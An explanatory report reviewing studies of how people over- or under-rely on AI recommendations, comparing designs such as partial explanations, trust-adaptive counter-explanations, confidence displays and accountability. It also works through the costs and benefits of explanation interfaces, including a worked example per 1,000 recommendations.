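A partial explanation gives some of the reasons and leaves the user to work out the rest. It addresses passive reading, in which people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (Sander de Jong and others, 2025) tested partial explanations in two experiments with 264 and 210 people. They reduced overreliance more than no explanation did, but no more than full explanations.

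If leaving something out made people think harder, and the thinking helped, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. The result is more consistent with the benefit coming from the information in the explanation. A partial explanation might still be preferable if it were quicker to read, but users would need some of the saved time to work out what was missing.

De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI. This is a serious limitation, since people who can't judge a case alone depend most on the recommender being right. The finding also fits the maze studies, in which people relied on the AI more when checking it took more effort.

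### Responding to the user's current trust

The designs so far treat all users alike, however much they trust the system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what the system showed as a person's trust rose and fell. In their experiments, members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in a two-step workflow. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

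Trust predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they disagreed and it was right, they kept their own diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across tasks, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are high partly because the researchers calculated them from averages at each level of trust, which smooth out differences between individuals.

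These figures show that a two-step workflow doesn't remove the influence of trust. Every doctor had already recorded a diagnosis, yet those who trusted the AI more still switched to wrong advice more often. But the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it, so something else could explain part of the relationship. For example, doctors who knew less about a condition may have both trusted the AI more and switched more often.

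When trust fell below 5, the system added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it instead gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation. A doctor might read that bronchitis was the likely diagnosis, but that some of the symptoms could suggest a different one. Counter-explanations address trusting users' lack of doubt by giving them an alternative to consider.

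When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance also fell, so users had not simply become more willing to reject advice. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait.

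A pause also reduced overreliance among trusting users when no explanation was shown. In a further test with the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made these users wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's advice and giving a final answer. When trust was low, the system displayed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, then gave its advice, but this did not help. Extra time seems to help people who would otherwise accept advice too quickly, but it doesn't give people who already doubt the system a reason to trust it more.

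Most of these experiments used a simulated AI. The researchers also tried the method with a real language model, which generated ten chains of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer. For trusting users, the system looked for a chain that had reached the other answer and showed it as a counter-explanation. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Only 30 people took part in each condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

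Choosing counter-explanations this way has an advantage over asking a model to invent an objection. When all ten lines of reasoning agree, the system has no counter-explanation to show, so users are more likely to see one when there is disagreement, which can be a sign that the answer is wrong.

Comparing people at the same level of trust is problematic because the explanations could themselves change who trusted the system. The trusting users in one condition may therefore have differed from those in another. When the researchers counted every problem on which the user and the AI disagreed, the benefits were smaller but mostly still present. These smaller benefits are the safer estimate of what the method achieves.

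This design would also be hard to use outside an experiment, because it needs a measure of how much the user trusts the system. In the experiment, the system got this by asking 30 times. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, for example from how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate had a correlation of about 0.5 with the trust people reported. When used to detect high or low trust, none had an F1 score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Several also used the correct answers, which a workplace system often wouldn't have.

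High trust is sometimes warranted. Someone who rates their trust in an excellent recommender at 9 out of 10 may be well calibrated, and a counter-explanation could then lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems could compare the user's trust with the AI's accuracy. They also warn against using a model of users' trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the system keeps such a model.

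### Showing confidence case by case

A system that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can show users its confidence in each recommendation. This helps users who otherwise know, at best, how reliable the system is on average. A low confidence figure can also draw attention to a wrong recommendation that doesn't surprise the user. A two-step workflow can't do this, because it relies on the user's own answer differing from the recommendation.

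In a 2006 study, McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display with 30 flight instructors, who flew approaches in a simulator while an aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence update as conditions changed. Pilots with the updating display had fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy.

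This is good evidence that professionals can use confidence to decide when to follow an aid, but the pilots also got quick feedback. An aircraft responds to a wrong action within moments, so they could compare the display with what happened next. Loan officers and radiologists seldom find out so quickly whether a decision was wrong.

Results with AI recommendations are less encouraging. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one of the ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain, and did no better than an explanation alone. The doctors who switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high could also see confidence figures that matched its real accuracy. People may notice a number without changing what they do, especially if it appears with every case and is usually high.

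Users can read a confidence figure quickly, so most of the work falls to developers, who have to make sure it is accurate. If a system reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, users have a reason to skip checks they need. Even an accurate figure can't identify every error, because some high-confidence recommendations will still be wrong.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

Some users don't check because a mistake would have little consequence for them. Telling them they will be held accountable for the quality of their decisions gives them a reason to check, and it requires no change to the screen. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with 181 participants who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

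The benefit depends on what people are held responsible for. If an organisation holds people responsible for accuracy but also sets a demanding speed target, the target may cancel out the benefit.

Professionals may also respond differently from volunteers. In the simulator study where every pilot shut down an engine after a false alert, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Perhaps professionals already assume that they will have to account for their decisions, so telling them adds little. Feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, since more conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

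Accountability may lead people who fear blame to reject good recommendations. Many people in Chan's lending experiments avoided explanations, and a rule that punishes staff for what they knew could lead staff to do the same, unless it also holds them responsible for looking at the explanations.

### Explaining the difference from what the user expected

If a doctor expected to give 100 ml of fluid but the system recommends 300 ml, its explanation may not compare the two amounts. An explanation focused on the difference would be shorter than a full account and more likely to expose a mistake.

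In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce such explanations for household robots and other systems that one person uses repeatedly. Their example is a robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio. The owner knows that the cake has to stay cool, so an explanation that repeats this is useless. The owner wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge, and the answer might be that it is too big or that the patio is colder than they think.

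In this proposal, the robot's knowledge consists of facts about the situation and rules about how the world works. If the robot and its owner reach different conclusions, they must disagree about at least one fact or rule that the robot used. The robot uses its record of earlier conversations to estimate which facts and rules the owner already accepts. It then leaves those out and explains with the fact or rule most likely to be new to the owner.

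The approach depends on the system knowing or guessing what the user expected. With two options, it can assume the user expected the one it didn't recommend, but with ten possible diagnoses it could easily compare its recommendation with one the user didn't expect. It could ask the user, which takes time, or predict the answer from the user's past behaviour, which requires keeping a record of that behaviour and may fail in unusual cases. A two-step workflow would solve this problem, because the user has just entered the answer they expected.

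The proposal is also designed for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules. A neural network that recommends a dose has no list of beliefs to compare with the doctor's, so developers would need another way to find out why it preferred 300 ml to 100 ml. Ghosh and colleagues report that in earlier work, partial and contrastive explanations reduced overreliance and, in some cases, improved long-term learning. But they discuss the two kinds together, so their summary doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from addressing the user's expectation.

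These explanations don't help users catch errors they share with the system, because users have no reason to ask about them. If a doctor and the system both wrongly believe that a patient has healthy kidneys, an explanation that leaves out shared beliefs would omit that one even if the doctor asked. A full explanation that listed normal kidney function as a reason would at least give the doctor a chance to question it.

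### Do people start to ignore the prompts?

De Jong objects that designs that force reflection may all stop working with repeated use, because people may learn to dismiss them automatically, as they do security warnings. The comparison is plausible, but de Jong does not test it. The closest evidence is that Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of permission prompts, though this is not conclusive.

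The trials of these designs were too short to test the objection. Participants in the meal experiment answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, and those in the writing experiment completed five tasks in about an hour. De Jong notes that researchers have mostly evaluated forced reflection in single sessions like these. A pharmacist could see the same prompt more often in one morning than any of these participants did.

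Showing an intervention too often can reduce its value even within one session. Srinivasan and Thomason compared showing counter-explanations only when users' trust was high with showing them on every problem. Constant counter-explanations generally helped less. When the AI was overconfident, trusting users who saw them constantly did worse than those who saw none. The researchers suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always see them. People could also learn from constant exposure that objections carry no information, since the same kind appears with both right and wrong answers.

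Both results are reasons to interrupt people less often. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the strongest designs only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision. The system then has to predict which cases those are, perhaps from its own uncertainty. If it predicts poorly, people will learn to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that a recommendation is safe, and may check unprompted cases less than before.

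De Jong describes two longer studies of how people use AI advice. In a 2025 field study by Kahr and others, logistics professionals came to trust a planning system over time although they recognised its imperfections. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players in a 2026 study and found that whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with AI feedback. Neither study, as de Jong describes it, tested whether a compulsory question or pause keeps working, but they suggest that users' trust and habits change over a longer period than a laboratory session covers.

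Even if people kept responding to the prompts over long use, those who reflect only when the software requires it may lose the habit of doing so unprompted. They would then be worse prepared if their employer changed the tool. Experienced staff may also resent a system that withholds advice they can judge. De Jong suggests adapting the amount of support to the user's competence, but this requires the system to assess that competence, and gives professionals less control over how they work and learn.

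In the Berlin simulations, practice with real failures helped people catch later failures of the same kind. Such practice avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't interrupt every decision. It could be combined with prompts on doubtful cases, but a fair test would have to follow the same users for weeks and count the wrong recommendations they accepted when no prompt appeared.

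## When is an explanation interface worth its cost?

Prompts that make people check use up time and goodwill. Explanations also require an organisation to build and run the interface and users to spend time reading, and they will lead some users to make worse decisions. They are worth providing if they prevent enough harm, or if people other than the user need them.

### What an explanation costs

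Researchers seldom measure the costs of explanations. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024), a review, found that even papers comparing explanation methods mostly ignore each method's cost.

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) lists seven kinds of cost. The first is design, because no single method suits every product or every country's rules. The second is accuracy, since an organisation may choose a weaker system that it can explain. Banks have cited explainability as one reason for not adopting better AI systems to detect money laundering. Storing a record of every decision is expensive and can conflict with privacy law. Explanations can also expose trade secrets, help fraudsters avoid detection, commit an organisation to a rule it later wants to change, and delay new products.

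Producing explanations also takes storage, computing time and energy, as *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) points out. The amounts are small for one decision but add up. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical credit card company that explains every transaction, including those it never flagged. At one cent per explanation, 100 million transactions a day would cost the company $1 million a day, mostly for explanations that customers don't want.

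Explanations slow users down and sometimes lead to worse decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters of them also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word. Although the researchers started timing only once it was complete, people who saw the extremely persuasive version took much longer to answer than the others.

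The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase seemed to come at least as much from wrong predictions as from right ones. That last comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that readers spent extra time without getting better at spotting errors.

Explanations based on past examples can have a similar drawback. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), these explanations lowered a measure of how well people kept their own correct answers when given wrong advice. The reduction was between 1.0% and 24.6%, so its size is very uncertain.

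### The worked example per 1,000 recommendations

In the worked example, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Accepting a wrong one costs $500, rejecting a right one costs $100, and reading an explanation takes $2 of the user's time. The table compares three habits with accepting every recommendation without reading its explanation, and excludes the cost of building the interface.

| | Read after conflicts | Read every time | Reject every surprise unread |
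|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Losses avoided | $10,000 | $12,500 | $20,000 |
| Cost of reading | $270 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Cost of rejecting right advice | $190 | $1,900 | $9,500 |
| Net saving | $9,540 | $8,600 | $10,500 |

A user who reads explanations only after conflicts saves $10,000 at a cost of $460. If the other figures stay the same, reading after conflicts saves more than it costs when a wrong acceptance costs more than $23. Reading every time is better only above $688.

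In the last column, explanations would have to expose about 55% of errors, instead of 50%, to be a better choice than rejecting every surprising recommendation without reading its explanation. However, users who reject every surprise accept only what they already expected, so they get little from the recommender. An organisation with figures like these should perhaps ask whether it needs the recommender before it pays for explanations.

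The cost of building and maintaining the interface matters most when errors cost little. Suppose it is $200,000 a year. Reading explanations after conflicts saves $9.54 per recommendation, so the interface would pay for itself at about 21,000 recommendations a year. If a wrong acceptance cost $50, the saving would be 54 cents per recommendation, and the interface would need about 370,000 recommendations a year to pay for itself.

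The figure of $688 assumes that people read every explanation they are shown, as high stakes seem to require. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs $1,000. Reading every explanation then saves $21,100, compared with $19,540 for reading only after conflicts. This advantage would disappear if reading so many explanations made users slightly careless, so that they caught fewer than about 47% of the errors instead of 50%. A trusting user may also ignore every explanation that accompanies an expected answer. The organisation would then have paid to produce 865 explanations that nobody read, and users would still accept the 10 errors among those answers.

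The table leaves out the benefit of sceptical users accepting more correct advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written reasons raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall advice, and by 3.8 points among those who also saw the separate verdicts. If explanations led users to accept another 3% of the 950 correct recommendations in the worked example, that would save $2,850. This benefit is smallest for the people who trust the recommender most, because they already accept nearly everything it recommends.

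### Can the reader use the reasons?

In the worked example, reading the explanation exposes half of the errors, but in practice the chance of catching an error depends on the decision. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested how this chance changes as decisions get harder. They asked 200 participants to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI prediction appeared above each biography. For 97 participants, highlighting also showed which words had counted most for and against the prediction.

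The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The 0.2 is there because random guessing among five professions would give each a fifth of the answers. A score of 0 means that everyone agreed, and a score of 1 means that people might as well have guessed. The biographies that the AI got wrong scored from 0.1 to 0.66, so between 92% and 47% of people had agreed on an answer.

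On easy biographies, people who saw highlighting accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and for the hardest ones highlighting may have increased overreliance. This is probably because a reader who can tell that a biography describes a teacher can also see that the AI gave too much weight to a misleading word. If the biography could describe either a teacher or a professor, the reader has no firm answer to compare with the AI's.

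The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The effect of highlighting on agreement with wrong predictions changed with difficulty (p = .039), but its effect on accuracy did not clearly change (p = .118). Participants also earned only a penny per right answer, so they had little reason to study the highlighting.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations when people have many easy decisions to make, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. This makes sense if moderators can check a few highlighted words faster than they can read the whole post. If the post is only two lines long, reading it is probably just as quick, and the highlighting adds little.

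The result is compatible with the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped most on hard mazes, because the two tasks were hard in different ways. The hard mazes took a long time to solve, and a highlighted path made it easy to check the one right exit. The hard biographies took no longer to read but had more than one plausible answer. Explanations can save effort on a long task, but they are less useful when the reader can't recognise the right answer even with an explanation.

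Explanations don't always help, even when the decision is easy. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) recorded the brain activity of 34 people with electrodes while they identified objects in noisy images. People relied on the AI appropriately when their mental workload was low and overrelied on it when their workload was high. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI had no significant effect in either case. Seeing where the AI found an object may not help much if the image is too noisy for the person to recognise it.

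An AI's written reasoning can help users a lot when they have the material to check it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its reasoning got 72.5%. The reasoning group followed more of the AI's right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%).

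The same researchers also asked 100 people to work out the missing part of a visual pattern. Written reasons, heatmaps and probabilities did not clearly improve on the AI's answer alone. A plausible reason for the difference from the LSAT task is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, while a reader has to match a written description of a pattern to the picture piece by piece. There were only 20 people in each group, and explanations by human experts raised LSAT accuracy only to 55.5%, so the benefit may depend on how particular explanations were written.

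When users can't check an answer themselves, the explanation can at least give them arguments for and against it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The rates below for wrong answers follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

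| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that only showing people arguments for and against an answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures don't support this, because people who saw the model's full reasoning judged just as accurately. With 25 people in each group, small differences could also be due to chance. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the full reasoning, but also fewer right ones. That is better when accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

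People also have to think reading is worth their time. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people paper explanations of songs a music recommender had chosen for them. The explanations varied in completeness (how much of the system they described) and soundness (how accurately they described it). People with the most complete explanations found reading more worth the effort, even though they had more to read.

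People whose explanations were complete but oversimplified gave the most favourable ratings, more than three times as positive as those from people with less complete explanations. Yet they trusted their explanations the least. Each group had only four or five people, so this is weak evidence. A researcher also asked participants after each song why the system had chosen it, which gave them a reason to read the explanations that ordinary listeners don't have. Still, a designer who shortens an explanation to save time may remove information that users find worth reading.

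### Always visible, on demand or after a conflict

An explanation that is always visible suits people who have no expectations yet, such as new staff, because they can't tell which recommendations deserve a closer look. For experienced users it mostly adds clutter, and it can also do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors made less accurate diagnoses when every recommendation came with an explanation, although the same kind of explanation helped when shown only at moments of low trust. Their system responded to trust, not to conflicts, so this is indirect evidence that the timing of explanations matters.

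On-demand explanations take none of users' time until they want one, and the system can wait until then to produce them. But users see them only if they become suspicious and bother to click. A layered design could make the first step easier by showing a short reason and keeping the rest behind a link. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a similar design that gives specific reasons first and a general account of the system on request.

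A conflict-triggered explanation opens by itself when the recommendation differs from the user's own answer. In the worked example, it would appear 135 times in 1,000, in exactly the cases where reading it is worthwhile. Unlike an on-demand explanation, it reaches people who disagree with the system but wouldn't click to open one.

To show an explanation only when a recommendation conflicts with what the user expected, the system needs a record of the user's answer first. If recording it took an extra $5 of time per case, it would cost $5,000 per 1,000 recommendations, more than half of what is saved by reading explanations only after conflicts. The added cost is close to zero where people already record their answer, as a doctor does by entering a prescription before seeing the system's response. Where they don't, an on-demand explanation is probably the better choice.

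An always-visible explanation has the best chance of exposing a wrong recommendation that matches what the user expected, but only if the user reads it even when the recommendation doesn't surprise them.

### What else could the money buy?

Confidence scores can flag errors that don't surprise the user, but they also affect how much people rely on the AI. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of 288 people judging loan applications, participants relied on the AI more when it showed high confidence. Explanations based on factor weights did not make their decisions more accurate. A badly calibrated score could therefore do more harm than an uninformative explanation.

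The AI's confidence may be more useful for deciding whether to use its answer or the person's. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the probabilities of its two most likely answers were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule still needs to be tested with new people and puzzles.

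Spending money on improving the recommender can prevent errors whether or not they would have surprised users. In the worked example, lowering the error rate from 5% to about 3.1% would save as much as having users read explanations after conflicts, even if nobody read any. Greater accuracy also makes the interface less valuable. At an error rate of 1%, reading after conflicts would save only about $1,590 per 1,000 recommendations, assuming that right and wrong advice each led to conflicts as often as before. An interface that was a good investment for an early version of a recommender may not be worth maintaining for a later, more accurate one.

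A colleague can bring knowledge that no explanation contains. Suppose a colleague reviews each surprising case for $20 and, like the user who reads explanations, wrongly rejects 2% of the correct recommendations. The colleague would have to catch 25 of the 40 surprising errors to save slightly more than the explanations do. That seems achievable for someone who examines the case before seeing the recommendation. Second opinions could also have stopped more of the dangerous doses in the intensive care simulation. But having a colleague also review the 865 expected cases would cost $17,300 and prevent at most $5,000 in losses.

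An independent audit can cover those cases more cheaply by checking a random sample against outside information. The audit would mainly measure the error rate, because the sample would contain few of the errors in a large workload. In the worked example, a reasonably confident estimate is expected to take about 260 checks, which would cost $5,200 at $20 each. An organisation could spread that cost over tens of thousands of recommendations, but would have to repeat the audit after each major update. Users could then skip explanations on the basis of a measured error rate, not only because they hadn't noticed any errors.

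### Why low use doesn't prove low value

Explanations can be worth keeping even if people rarely open them. In the diary study by Bunt and colleagues, participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries. In the worked example, a sensible user opens only 13.5% of the explanations, but those account for the entire saving.

Where errors are rare but serious, an explanation interface can be worth its cost even if users seldom open it. Suppose users open five explanations per 1,000 recommendations, and one in 50 of those views prevents a loss of $100,000. The interface then saves an average of $10,000 per 1,000 recommendations. At 1,000 recommendations a month, it would prevent one loss every ten months on average, so a short trial could easily miss the benefit.

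Low use can also mean that the explanations are useless, but a count of clicks can't show whether that is the reason. It is better to measure how often people change their decision after opening an explanation, and how often the change turns out to be right. Where mistakes do little harm, an organisation could also withhold explanations from a random set of cases and compare the results.

Kulesza and colleagues found that people seldom referred to a general description of how their music recommender worked. Among those who did, half correctly described the recommendation process, a higher share than for any other explanation. They may simply have been the most curious participants, but the finding is a reason not to drop an explanation just because people rarely open it.

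Some explanations should get less use over time if they work. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make, which can improve people's own decisions. Someone who has learned from these explanations needs fewer later, and may also form more accurate expectations, which makes wrong recommendations easier to notice. Falling use alone is therefore not enough to tell whether people have learned from the explanations or lost interest.

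Other explanations are for people who never use the recommender. A rejected loan applicant needs to know the reasons in order to correct a mistake or appeal. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* describes the legal duties as of 2020. American banks had to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, whether or not they used an algorithm. European data protection law required "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated decision had legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. Where such a duty applies, the organisation can choose how to meet it, but must provide the explanation even if its own staff don't read it.

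Investigators also need explanations after something has gone wrong. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) notes that explanations of a serious accident can help determine who was responsible and prevent similar accidents. An investigator already knows there was an error and may have weeks to find it, so a record too long for a busy doctor to read can still be valuable.

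For appeals and investigations, the organisation needs an accurate record of what the system did, but it doesn't need to show that record beside every recommendation. It could remove a panel that distracts its staff and still keep the underlying data. Storing the data has drawbacks, especially when it includes personal information, so the organisation would have to decide how much to keep and for how long. It should also check that the record accurately reflects how the system reached its answer, because a convincing but inaccurate account could mislead the people handling an appeal or accident inquiry, just as it can mislead a user.
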